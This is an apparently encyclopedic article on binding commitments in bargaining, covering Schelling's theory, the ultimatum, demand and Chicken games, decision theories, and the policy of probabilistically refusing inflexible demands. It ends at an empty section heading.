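# Binding oneself to an inflexible demand in bargaining, and what happens when rivals expect it

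## The bargaining problem and what it means to bind oneself

In bargaining theory, commitment is the tactic of giving up one's freedom to settle for less. A buyer who visibly cannot pay more than a certain price leaves the seller to choose between that price and no sale. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that being unable to concede in this way often strengthens a bargainer's position. Economists, philosophers and writers on decision theory disagree about how well the tactic works on an opponent who expects it.

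The tactic matters because many deals have no natural price. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a used car that is worth $5,000 to the only seller in town and $8,000 to the only buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and the price determines how they split the $3,000 joint gain. The seller gets a tenth of it at $5,300 and nine tenths at $7,700. There are no rival offers to settle the price, so if the buyer seems stubborn enough about $5,300, the seller can take a tenth of the gain or nothing.

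Schelling calls this situation pure bargaining, in which each side goes mainly by what it expects the other to accept. Both would rather take a poor price than have no sale, and each knows this about the other. Schelling writes that "there is no resting place," because whatever price they are discussing, at least one of them would retreat from it if pressed, and the other knows that.

### Three games

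Most of the argument about commitment relies on three small games. In the ultimatum game, an experimenter provides $10. One player, the proposer, names a split in whole dollars, with at least $1 for each side. The other player either accepts the split or refuses it, in which case both get nothing. They play once, with no counter-offer and no reputation to protect.

The demand game has no first mover. Each player names a sum without knowing the other's. If the two sums total $10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Economists usually call this game divide-the-dollar. The forum post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses it and calls it the "symmetrical ultimatum game".

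In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can drive on or swerve. A's payoff comes first in the table.

| | B drives on | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives on** | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| **A swerves** | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |

Two terms are enough to analyse all three. A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player could gain by changing alone.

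Take the demand game. If A asks for $7, the best B can do is ask for $3, and if B asks for $3, the best A can do is ask for $7. That makes $7 and $3 an equilibrium. But the same reasoning works for $5 and $5, for $9 and $1, and for every other pair of whole-dollar demands that adds up to $10, which makes nine equilibria. Anbarci, in *Divide-the-Dollar Game Revisited*, counts this as a major drawback of the game: every division of the money is an equilibrium outcome. (There is even an equilibrium in which both ask for the full $10 and go home with nothing, since no demand earns anything against an opponent who wants it all.)

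Chicken has two obvious equilibria, in each of which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third, both randomise. If the other driver goes straight with probability *p*, going straight is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average and swerving is worth −*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 5/104, a little under 5%. When both drivers go straight with that probability, each expects about −0.05, slightly worse than if both had swerved.

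The ultimatum game also has many Nash equilibria, even though it looks more promising because someone has to move first. Suppose the second player plans to refuse anything under $4 and the proposer offers exactly $4. Offering less would get the proposer nothing, offering more would waste money, and the second player does best by accepting. The same reasoning holds for any other sum from $1 to $9. Economists usually discard all but one of these equilibria because they don't find a plan to refuse $3 believable. Once the $3 has been offered, refusing it costs the second player $3. Subgame perfection requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point the game could reach, so the second player accepts any offer and the proposer offers $1.

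People do not play this way. In the experiments Yudkowsky cites, 85% of proposers offer at least $4, and second players accept $5 in 96% of cases, $3 in 45% and $1 in 20%. At these rates, the supposedly rational offer of $1 earns the proposer $1.80 on average, while an even split earns $4.80.

So assuming that each side responds optimally to the other does not determine the division in the demand game or in Chicken. It determines the division in the ultimatum game only if we also assume that the second player cannot fix its reply in advance.

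### Binding oneself

A player with no advantage in the existing game can try to change the game by making a commitment, an act that removes or penalises the player's own later option to accept less than a stated demand. This produces an inflexible demand, which the player will not or cannot lower whatever the rival does. A self-binder is an agent that could have bargained flexibly but chose to make its demand inflexible. The responder is the party that faces the demand and must concede or lose the deal.

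In the demand game, a player visibly committed to demanding $9 leaves the responder a choice between $1 and nothing. In Chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other driver a choice between payoffs of −1 and −100. The second player in an ultimatum game can also be a self-binder. If that player is committed to refusing everything under $9, the proposer must concede or lose the deal, which makes the proposer the responder in the sense used here.

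Writers on LessWrong and related forums often call the holder of an inflexible demand a "rock", since neither argument nor waiting will change its demand. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, on the now archived explainer site Arbital, describes a second player who would like to resemble a rock inscribed with a refusal of everything under $9, and a proposer who would like to resemble a rock inscribed with an offer of $1. Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* uses "stone" for much the same thing, a player whose behaviour is very deterministic in a game with known payoffs.

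Some acts bind more firmly than others, and Schelling's example of a house sale shows the range. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, the seller knows it, and the buyer would like to pay $16,000. Announcing "I will not go above $16,000" does not change what the buyer would gain by paying more. At $18,000 the buyer would still come out $2,000 ahead, and the seller can work that out.

Suppose the buyer now makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Buying the house at $18,000 would then cost $23,000 in all, so the buyer would rather walk away. A forfeit of $1,000 would still leave the buyer willing to pay up to $19,000. To make every price above $16,000 worse than no sale, the forfeit must exceed $4,000, the buyer's whole gain at that price. Even then, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, which would release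 the buyer from the commitment.

A bargainer cannot get out of an irrevocable commitment by paying a penalty. To isolate this case, Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so any offer made with them is final and everyone knows it. Much of the later theoretical argument assumes commitments this strong, but most real ones are more like the bet.

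### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Suppose a responder is offered $1 out of $10. If it considers only the current choice, it accepts, because $1 is better than nothing. A best responder is an agent that always reasons this way, taking whatever is best for it now and ignoring how the demand came about.

The responder could instead have chosen a policy, which is a rule set before any offer arrives for how to answer each possible offer. Policies matter when other people can predict them, because the prediction can change what they offer. The table gives the responder's earnings under three policies, first against a proposer who foresees the policy and makes the most profitable offer it allows, then against one who offers $1 regardless.

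| Responder's policy | Proposer foresees the policy | Proposer offers $1 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | $1 | $1 |
| Refuse anything under $5 | $5 | $0 |
| Refuse anything under $9 | $9 | $0 |

Refusing low offers pays only if enough proposers predict the refusal. Consider a responder who refuses everything under $5. If a share *r* of proposers foresee this and offer $5, while the rest offer $1 regardless, the responder earns 5*r* dollars on average. Accepting any offer earns a certain $1, so refusing pays more when over one in five proposers foresee it.

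In the last row, though, refusing everything under $9 does even better by the same arithmetic, and a player who does that is also making an inflexible demand. Foresight alone therefore does not single out an even split. The proposer can also have a policy, such as never giving in to people who insist on $9.

### Four decision theories and an offer of $1

Whether a rational agent may stick to a policy of refusing once the $1 has been offered depends on how one defines rational choice. Decision theorists mostly agree, in outline, that an agent should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability given the option, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, the central dispute is over what "given the option" means.

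In causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an act by imagining doing it, holding fixed everything the act does not cause, and looking at what follows. By the time the responder sees the $1 offer, the proposer has moved, and nothing the responder does can raise it. Accepting yields $1 and refusing yields nothing, so a causal decision theorist accepts. This is the reasoning behind the standard answer in economics.

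Evidential decision theory recommends the act that the agent would be happiest to learn it had performed. It differs from causal decision theory when an act is a symptom of something. If fondness for cats were a sign of a parasite one might already carry, an evidential decision theorist would have a reason not to pet the cat, while a causal one would go ahead. In the ultimatum game, both theories recommend accepting the $1. The responder can already see the offer, so refusing would give no new evidence about its size and would lose the $1.

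Logical decision theory is a family of newer theories, most of them developed outside academic philosophy. In these theories, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. If the proposer worked out the responder's reply before making the offer, then "refuse $1" affects how much the proposer offers as well as whether the responder collects the dollar. A logical responder can therefore refuse $1, and can hold out for as much as $9 against a proposer who merely best-responds. The answer is much less clear when both players reason this way. Yudkowsky reports that nobody has formally derived one, and suggests informally that the responder accept low offers only some of the time, just rarely enough that the proposer does not profit from making them. The theories are also unfinished because, according to Arbital, there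 is no general method yet for computing what would follow if a decision procedure had a different output.

An updateless agent acts on the policy that looked best before a given piece of information arrived. The standard illustration is a thought experiment called Parfit's hitchhiker. A selfish driver who is very good at spotting lies finds a stranded traveller in the desert and offers a lift to town for $1,000, payable on arrival. A traveller who follows causal or evidential decision theory would see no reason to pay once in town, so the driver, foreseeing this, leaves them in the desert. An updateless traveller gets the lift and pays on arrival, because paying was part of the policy that got them out of the desert.

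If refusing a $1 offer was part of the best policy before the offer came, an updateless responder still refuses it afterwards, even though it knows it could take the dollar. Martín Soto stresses in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that an updateless agent decides beforehand whether its action should depend on a piece of information, which is different from being afraid to learn it. Many logical decision theories are updateless. One that is not may have trouble here, because a responder that treats the $1 offer as settled no longer counts its own reply as bearing on the size of the offer.

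Some philosophers doubt that this is a rival account of rationality. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that decision theorists have long accepted that an agent would sometimes do better by being irrational. On that view, a disposition to refuse $1 may well be worth having, but refusing is still a mistake when the offer comes. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* partly reconciles the two sides by proposing the name "commitment theory" for the newer approach. The name suits bargaining, where an agent with a predictable policy has in effect committed itself without needing a bet or a discarded steering wheel.

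### The dispute

There are three main views of the tactic. On Schelling's view, the side that visibly binds itself first wins the larger share, because a responder who must choose between a poor deal and no deal will take the poor deal. Yudkowsky and others reply that a responder who anticipates this should refuse often enough to make the demand unprofitable. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes agents on both sides hurrying to bind themselves before they learn what the other has done, which points to a third view, that neither side has a built-in advantage. The views differ on whether it matters how an inflexible demand came about, whether the side that binds itself gains by hiding this, and what happens when the responder cannot see the commitment or when both sides bind themselves.

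## The view that binding oneself pays

Schelling begins his case for the tactic with pure bargaining, where the payoffs alone don't settle the price. One side makes the last concession only because it believes the other won't, and the other holds out because it expects that concession. Schelling therefore looked at tactics, especially those in which a bargainer irreversibly gives up some freedom of choice. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

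In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short retrospective from 1993, Schelling recalls getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which he had not read. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice. Fileva (2012) reports in *T. Shelling. Strategies of Commitment and Other Essays* that he credited the idea to Xenophon, who some 2,400 years earlier had welcomed an impassable ravine behind his soldiers because it meant they could be safe only by winning.

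### A demand for $9

Suppose A and B can talk for an hour about how to divide $10 in whole dollars, with at least $1 for each. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. A asks for $9, but B points out that A would rather have $5 than nothing, so A's demand has no force. B's demand for $5 is no stronger, since B would rather have $4 than nothing.

Now suppose that, before B makes any similar commitment, A signs an enforceable contract to pay a third party $10 if A settles for less than $9. A would lose $2 by settling for $8 and $5 by settling for $5, but would lose nothing if the two reached no deal. A therefore prefers no deal to any split that gives A less than $9, and B can verify this by reading the contract. If B best-responds, B takes $1 rather than nothing, and A collects $9 without paying the penalty.

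The contract costs A nothing if it works, because the penalty applies only to outcomes that don't happen. Schelling contrasts this with another way a house buyer could make $16,000 his true maximum price. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, and the house would then be worth only $16,000 to him. But he would gain no more from buying at $16,000 than from leaving the business where it was and paying the higher price.

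A also does not need to deceive B. Schelling distinguishes lying about facts, such as one's income, from the tactical problem that remains when each side knows everything about the other. People are easier to convince of something true than of something false, so A makes the claim "I will not take less" true and then shows B the evidence. The tactic therefore works when B is fully informed, and B may be harder to persuade when confused.

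A's contract in effect turns open bargaining into an ultimatum game with A as the proposer. Schelling makes a similar comparison at the end of his essay, where he uses a two-by-two game to describe the first commitment as a kind of first move. The advantage goes to whoever binds first, so B could have collected the $9 by signing the same contract a minute earlier.

### What makes each device binding

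Few bargainers have a notary and a willing third party available. Most of Schelling's examples are instead institutions that bind a bargainer to a demand less neatly.

One way to be bound is to negotiate without the authority to concede. Suppose a board of directors authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for several months, so nobody can raise the offer in the meantime. The limit would be much less effective if the seller could telephone the directors. Schelling finds the same structure in American diplomacy. An executive branch that is free to take the best deal available may end up conceding, because its partners believe it would rather concede than break off talks. It can hold its position if a statute fixes that position and Congress clearly won't reconvene in time to change the law.

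Bargainers can also bind themselves by using an agent whose incentives differ from their own. A private citizen in a dispute over a car accident can't threaten to sue as convincingly as an insurance company, because the company has other claims to settle later and a reputation for backing down would hurt it in those.

Union leaders can lose the power to concede by stirring up their own members. Suppose a union wants $2 an hour and expects management to offer $1.60. Its officials tell the members that the company can afford $2, and perhaps even that negotiators who come back with much less are incompetent. Accepting $1.60 might now cost the officials their jobs, or the members might strike anyway. Management faces a strike that the officials cannot prevent, although it was the officials who gave up the power to prevent it. (Schelling is careful to call this a plausible purpose of such agitation.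 An observer can seldom tell a calculated use of the tactic from an accidental one.)

A penalty payable to a third party, like the house buyer's bet, binds only if the third party insists on it, and the rival may be able to pay them to waive it. The rival would then be negotiating with the third party, who the self-binder hopes is harder to reach or has less reason to give way. Schelling suggests two ways to strengthen the contract. The buyer could bet with so many people that finding and paying them all would cost too much. Or specialised firms might arise to hold such contracts. Their business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating, so no single offer could tempt them.

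A bargainer can bind itself through its reputation, without a contract. A union that deals with many plants can say that a concession at one would cost it money at the others, and a company with one plant and one union can't make the same argument. But the people among whom the union has its reputation must be able to see both the original demand and the final settlement. The company can therefore weaken the commitment by insisting on secret talks, or by replacing part of the wage with fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly rate. If the two sides expect to deal with each other again, a bargainer can also stake its reputation with its opponent by saying, "If I gave way now, you would expect me to give way next time."

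A bargainer can also appeal to a principle to explain why the demand stops at one number rather than another close by. Schelling doubts that anyone could be firmly committed to $2.07½ an hour, since $2.02¼ looks much the same. A commitment to cost-of-living increases that happens to come out at $2.07½ is more convincing. If the bargainer has upheld the principle before, conceding would also damage a principle that was useful in earlier disputes and might be useful again.

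### Conditions for success

A commitment must be hard to undo, and the rival will look for ways to undo it. The rival can buy out third parties or argue that the commitment does not apply. If a union has pledged to demand pay in line with productivity, management can show that "productivity" has several meanings, until the members can no longer tell whether their leaders kept the pledge. Schelling adds that a shrewd opponent will sometimes supply the excuse for a moderate concession by proving that it is consistent with everything the other side has said. The opponent then cannot argue that the concession shows weakness, because it would not get the concession if it did.

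The responder must also know of the commitment and understand it. Schelling calls an invisible commitment a needless surrender of flexibility, since the self-binder gives up the option to settle but does not change what the other side does. A responder who does not understand the threat will not respond to it either. A responder who sees a commitment coming may be able to exploit this, for instance by being impossible to reach. But the responder must do so before the other side binds itself, because afterward the other side can no longer change its demand.

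When both sides can bind themselves, the advantage goes to whoever does so first. In Schelling's imagined society where "cross my heart" is absolutely binding, the buyer wins by saying "$16,000, cross my heart," unless the seller has already shouted "$19,000, cross my heart." If only members of a cult treat the words as binding, and everyone knows who they are, the members have the advantage over everyone else. Schelling expected real bargainers to differ in their ability to bind themselves too. Public opinion may bind a democratic government more easily than a totalitarian one, which on this view would give the democracy an advantage.

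Schelling did not think these conditions were easy to meet. He remarks in a footnote that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments, and that the many methods they can try are mostly ambiguous, uncertain or only occasionally available. So he claims only that if a bargainer can bind itself first, visibly and irrevocably, it gets the best end of the range. He regarded it as an empirical question who can do that in practice.

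### How the tactic fails

The simplest failure is a demand for more than the responder can concede. Suppose the house buyer has made the bet at $16,000, but the house is worth $17,000 to its owner. Any price between $17,000 and $20,000 would have suited them both, but the bet rules out that whole range. The sale fails because the buyer misjudged the range, and without the bet, the buyer could have recovered by offering more.

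Both sides may also commit to incompatible demands. Schelling imagines the cross-my-heart bargainers negotiating by mail, where each commitment takes effect when signed but becomes known to the other side only when delivered. If the other party has already signed its own commitment by the time a letter arrives, there is no sale, even though both wanted one.

How much this danger should deter a bargainer depends on the cost of a deadlock. In the $10 example, let *q* be the chance that B signs a letter demanding $9 before A's letter arrives. If A signs, A gets $9 if B has not signed and nothing if B has. Suppose that if A waits, they split the money evenly if B does not sign, and A accepts $1 if B does. Signing then earns A more on average when 9(1 − *q*) is greater than 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, which is true when *q* is below 80%. A can accept a high risk of deadlock here because a deadlock leaves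 A only $1 worse off than conceding. But B can make the same calculation, and if both sign, they get nothing.

Schelling noticed that the fear of both sides committing to incompatible demands can discourage people from making commitments. This fear gives an odd advantage to a party that everyone knows cannot receive messages. The other side cannot deter that party by committing first, because the party would never learn of the commitment, so the other side has to hold back.

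When a commitment fails, both sides usually want to undo it, because a threat that did not deter has no further use and carrying it out would hurt everyone. But different ways of undoing it lead to different settlements, so the parties have to bargain over which one to use. If the party that bound itself staked its reputation, it also needs a way to back down without appearing to. Schelling thought that two parties who both wanted a way out might still fail to find one.

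He developed these ideas in dealings between allies, as Fontaine (2024) points out in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*. The American officials he had worked with were negotiating over aid with friendly governments that expected to reach some agreement. Fontaine argues that the tactic is harder to use on an enemy, who may not normally deal with the other side by negotiating.

### Weakness and apparent irrationality

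If a bargainer gains from being unable to concede, some things that usually count as weaknesses can help. Schelling gives the example of a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. If he were calm and well dressed, the householder would think he had no reason to carry out the threat. Similarly, a government that can't collect taxes or control its balance of payments may receive aid that donors would refuse to a government able to help itself.

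The usual illustration is the game of Chicken. Schelling has a driver speed up until he can no longer stop. An article in the New Statesman lists feigning drunkenness and throwing away the steering wheel as tactics. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver who has visibly thrown away the wheel gets 5 against an opponent who best responds, instead of the slight loss that each driver expects when both randomise. A driver who commits is deliberately leaving the other the last chance to prevent a crash. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the last clear chance, which is about who was last able to prevent an accident.

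The risk is much greater than in the letter example, because two drivers who both throw out their steering wheels get −100 each. Suppose both would swerve if neither threw out a wheel. Throwing it out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver has done the same is below 5/104 (just under 5%). The comparable limit for the $9 letter was 80%.

A bargainer who cannot listen can gain the same advantage as one who cannot steer. The forum post *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* describes two parachutists who land far apart in unknown mountains and must find each other to win a prize. One has a radio that can transmit but not receive, having broken it on purpose. That parachutist announces a position and stays there, and the other has to climb for two days to reach it, unable to propose a meeting point in between.

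In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) concludes that "it may be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational." He treats irrationality as several different things, such as inconsistent values, poor calculation, failure to take in messages, and conflicting aims within an organisation. Each of these can make somebody harder to bargain down. He also repeats a report that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate attitudes, such as carelessness about their own injuries, that make them less open to threats and better able to coerce the staff.

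Schelling warns, though, that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate person. A driver who pretends to be drunk but still watches the road gives the other driver a reason to keep going. Throwing out the steering wheel is more convincing because the driver can no longer swerve, whatever their state of mind.

Several of Schelling's examples concern the party facing the threat. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Pirates gain little by threatening people who dare not pay, though the law looks cruel to the victims. The secret ballot works similarly, since voters who cannot prove how they voted are poor targets for intimidation. In the right circumstances, a responder can use the same tactic to make itself unable to give in. Schelling treats this as another commitment, which succeeds if the responder makes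 it before the threat.

### What later theorists kept

Game theorists absorbed much of this. Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Schelling's book helped turn the field towards analysing individual players' incentives. Game theorists of the 1950s mostly studied what coalitions could guarantee their members, and took for granted that people could commit themselves to promises and threats. They also often reduced a game to a single round in which everyone picks a complete plan at once, which tended to hide who moves when and what each player knows. Schelling's examples depended on those details. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to develop the later theory, credited him with first pointing out how much the ability to make firm commitments matters.

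Myerson also asks what makes a commitment hold. Courts can enforce contracts only if something commits the judges and officials to doing their jobs. He argues that people keep commitments that require a sacrifice when breaking them would change how others treat them afterwards. He illustrates this with a two-round game. In the first round, each player gets 30 if both are friendly, but a player who turns aggressive against a friendly partner gets 50. In the second, mutual friendliness gives each player 50 and mutual aggression gives each 20, and both are equilibria. Suppose the players expect a friendly second round only if both were friendly in the first. A player who turns aggressive in the first round then gains 20 now and loses 30 later, so neither does, provided they value a later payoff at more than two thirds of an immediate one.

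The threat to turn aggressive is credible because, once both players expect aggression, neither does better by being friendly alone. Reputation could hold a union to its $2 demand in the same way. If managers at other plants would take a settlement at $1.60 as a sign that the union always gives way, the union would lose more at those plants than it would save by avoiding a strike at this one.

The strength of a commitment therefore depends partly on the people it is meant to influence, who have to agree on what the self-binder has promised to do and what would count as backing down. Myerson calls it a paradox that a deterrent strategy requires coordination with the adversary, and he gives the example of Athens and Melos from Thucydides. Athens might have had a reputation for subjugating every island in the Aegean, or only those that Ionians had settled. The Melians were Dorians and argued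 for the second reading, and the threat failed to make them submit. The Athenians believed that the other islands accepted the first reading and would revolt if Athens spared Melos, so they mounted a costly expedition and destroyed it.

In more recent models, toughness can also provoke toughness. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) presents a bargaining game as a foundation for Schelling's ideas. In this game, risk-averse players have more reason to be aggressive against an aggressive opponent when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, an opponent's aggression gives them less reason to be aggressive, which is the reaction a player hopes for when making a binding demand.

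### The responder the argument assumes

In the $9 example, A's success depends on B choosing the best response to A's demand. Schelling makes the same assumption when he says the other party can take or leave a firm offer, and adds in brackets that it chooses to take it. A management that reasons this way concedes whether the union's officials roused the members last week or the members were furious all along, because it faces the same strike in both cases.

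Schelling knew that people do not always give in to a binding demand. The house buyer's bet succeeds "unless the seller is enraged and withholds the house in sheer spite," and elsewhere he mentions resistance out of sheer stubbornness. He treats both as exceptions, along with the case of a responder who has committed first.

Responders who refuse low offers may be too common to treat as exceptions. The final offer in an ultimatum game puts the second player in the position that a self-binder tries to create, and in the experiments described earlier only 20% of second players accepted $1. If *c* is the chance that the responder concedes, an irrevocable demand for $9 out of $10 earns 9*c* dollars on average. A bargainer who could otherwise expect an even split gains from the demand only if *c* is above about 56%. A responder who cared only about maximizing their own payoff would always concede,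 but at the experimental rate of 20%, the bargainer would have done better to stay flexible and take the $5.

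## The view that an anticipated commitment should be refused

A gains from binding itself to a demand for $9 only if the responder, B, concedes often enough, and B decides how often to concede. If A can foresee how B will answer, B can choose answers that leave A worse off for having bound itself. Yudkowsky and others therefore recommend a refusal policy, in which B rejects demands above the fair share (the division B treats as the benchmark, here $5 each) often enough that A does not gain by making them.

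Turning down every offer under $5 makes no allowance for honest disagreement about what is fair. Yudkowsky observes that if one side put the fair share at $5 and the other at $4.99, both would get nothing. B does better to refuse low offers only as often as needed to deter them.

### How often to refuse

Suppose A offers B *x* dollars out of $10, where *x* is below 5. A keeps 10 − *x* if B accepts and gets nothing otherwise. If B accepts with probability *p*, A expects *p*(10 − *x*) on average. A could have had $5 for certain by offering an even split, so the low offer does not pay as long as

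*p* < 5/(10 − *x*).

Under Yudkowsky's rule, B accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts lower offers with a probability just under this limit. At the limit, A would expect $5 from every offer and would have no reason to prefer the fair one. Yudkowsky wants A's expected gain to fall slightly as the offers get worse. In his example, B accepts $4 about 83% of the time, which gives A $4.98 on average and B $3.32. The table continues this pattern, with A expecting two cents less for each dollar the offer falls below $5.

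| A's offer to B | Limit, 5/(10 − *x*) | B accepts with probability | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.6% | 54.7% | $4.92 | $0.55 |
| $2 | 62.5% | 61.8% | $4.94 | $1.24 |
| $3 | 71.4% | 70.9% | $4.96 | $2.13 |
| $4 | 83.3% | 83.0% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $5 | 100% | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |

A player who commits to demanding $9 is in effect offering $1, so the first row covers A's contract with the third party. B concedes a little more than half the time, which leaves A with an average of eight cents less than an even split would bring. This costs B much more than A, since B averages 55 cents and would get a dollar by always conceding. B's refusals remove A's gain over an even split, but B is not trying to hurt A in return.

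If B always refuses, a $4 offer earns both sides nothing, although B could have kept most of its value without encouraging such offers. B could instead accept with a probability equal to the share on offer, so 10% for $1 and 40% for $4. This also deters A from making low offers, since A's expected gain is highest at an even split. But B turns down 60% of $4 offers when 17% would have been enough, and expects $1.60 from each instead of $3.32. If B applies the policy literally, it even turns down half of all even splits. Samin argues for Yudkowsky's rule on the ground that it has the highest acceptance rates B can use without becoming exploitable.

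The graded rule also earns B more than accepting everything if about one proposer in ten foresees it, compared with one in five for refusing everything under $5. The proportion is lower because B still collects 55 cents on average from a proposer who offers $1 regardless.

People in experiments refuse more often than the rule requires. At the acceptance rates that Yudkowsky cites, a proposer expects $2.16 from offering $2, $3.15 from $3 and $4.74 from $4. An even split is the best offer, but a low one reduces the proposer's expected gain by far more than a few cents. Yudkowsky suggests that people behave roughly as if they wanted the proposer to receive, on average, about as much as they were offered.

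He also sees a possible use for the extra severity. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, while a few "doves" accept it with probability 90%, which gives $6.30. A proposer who cannot tell them apart earns more on average by offering $3 than $5 once more than one responder in 14 is a dove. The others then have to refuse more often to make up for the doves. The same thing may happen with real people. Yudkowsky reads a published graph as showing that participants who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short test of whether people check their first intuition, accepted 92% of $4 offers and 99% of $5 offers. Against them, a $4 offer would earn the proposer $5.52 on average, and an even split only $4.95.

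### Where the rule came from

This view began with the problem of honest disagreement about fairness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines two programs that can read each other's source code and play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each program would total 12 from full cooperation or 8 from full defection. One program proposes to defect in a single round while the other always cooperates, which would give them totals of 14 and 9.

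The second program would gain by accepting, since 9 is better than 8. Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, because otherwise every program that reads its code will propose the same bargain. But it can safely accept some unequal bargains. If the other program sincerely believes that 12 each is unfair, the two could settle on 11 for the other program and 10 for the second. The other program would still get less than the 12 that the second program considers fair, so it gains nothing by distorting its own idea of fairness. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one.

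This version requires a way to shrink the total, for instance by cooperating in fewer rounds. The later rule gets the same effect by choosing at random, so it also works when the only options are to take the split or lose everything.

One commenter on the 2013 post proposed that each side receive the share the other considers fair for it. If A thinks it deserves $6 and B thinks they deserve $5 each, A gets $5, B gets $4 and they abandon the last dollar. B does better than the $3.32 it expects under the acceptance rule, and A does no worse. But A would also get $5 if it claimed to deserve $9, and B would then get only $1. Another commenter objected that A loses nothing by making the larger claim, so any ill will or a small error could lead A to make it. Under the acceptance rule, A has a reason to be fair because it expects to lose the few cents shown in the table if it claims more.

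### The same rule in Chicken

Samin extends the rule to other games. The responder needs to know three of the rival's payoffs: *F* under a fair agreement, *D* if the responder concedes, and *R* if the responder refuses. If the responder concedes with probability *p*, the rival expects *pD* + (1 − *p*)*R* from binding. This is less than the rival would get from a fair agreement if *p* is below (*F* − *R*)/(*D* − *R*). In the ultimatum game *R* is zero, and the threshold becomes the formula above.

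In Chicken, a fair agreement would be to toss a coin to decide who drives on. Each driver then has an even chance of 5 or −1, an average of 2. The limit on *p* is 102/105, or 97.1%, so Samin has the responder swerve with probability 97%. A driver who has thrown out the steering wheel then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the average of 2 from the coin toss.

This is far better for the responder than never swerving, which loses 100 every time. It is still worse than swerving for certain if the rival has gone ahead anyway, because the responder expects −0.97 − 3, or −3.97, instead of −1. Whether the policy is better overall than always swerving depends on how many rivals it deters. Suppose every rival would bind itself against a driver known to swerve, and a share *d* of them toss the coin instead when they meet this policy. The responder then expects 2*d* − 3.97(1 − *d*), which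 is better than −1 if *d* is at least about one half.

The responder's expected loss rises steeply against a rival with little to lose. If the rival lost only 10 in a crash, the limit on *p* would fall to 12/15, or 80%. A responder who still swerved 97% of the time would give such a rival an average payoff of 4.55. A responder who swerved only 80% of the time would expect −20.8 against a rival who was not deterred, and would have to deter about 87% of rivals to make the policy worthwhile. So a rival gains by seeming indifferent to a crash, and the responder can make a serious mistake by misjudging the rival's payoffs. Samin advises a responder who knows nothing about those payoffs to refuse every time.

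### Refusing the decision to bind

Once a driver has thrown out the steering wheel, nothing the responder does can make that driver turn, so a best responder turns instead. Defenders of refusal say the responder's real opponent is the driver a minute earlier, who is still deciding whether to throw the wheel out.

The $10 example has two such moments. At the first, A can sign the contract that commits it to $9 or stay flexible and expect $5. At the second, the contract exists and B answers. A's decision at the first moment depends on what A thinks B will do at the second. If A expects a best responder, signing is worth $9. If A expects the acceptance rule, signing is worth $4.92, so A does not sign. B's refusals cannot change a contract that already exists, but A is deterred from signing one if it expects them.

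A therefore gains nothing by destroying its own ability to respond, or by sending somebody else. When Schelling's board of directors sends an agent who has no authority to pay more than $16,000, the seller's refusal is aimed at the directors, who chose to send such an agent. Samin also denies that A can escape by binding itself before B has adopted a policy. Whenever B learns of the demand, it can give the answer that would have served it best if A had foreseen it.

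In the used-car example from Yudkowsky's entry, an even split of the $3,000 gain puts the price at $6,500 and gives the buyer and the seller $1,500 each. Suppose the buyer makes a binding bet never to pay more than $5,300. The buyer would gain $2,700 at that price, so the seller should agree with a probability just under 1,500/2,700, or 55.6%. The buyer's expected gain is then slightly less than $1,500, and the seller's is about $165, compared with $300 if the seller agreed every time.

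Proposers can use the rule as well. If the second player in an ultimatum game has bound itself to refuse anything under $9, the proposer can offer $9 with a probability of at most 55% and otherwise offer less, which the second player will refuse. Yudkowsky applies the rule only to demands that somebody designed, since it would be silly to leave a field unharvested because it yields an unfair amount of grain.

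This argument depends on B's policy affecting A's decision to commit. If A would have committed whatever it expected B to do, B's refusals cost B money without preventing the commitment, and A has a motive to become a bargainer who commits regardless of B's policy.

### Threats and warnings

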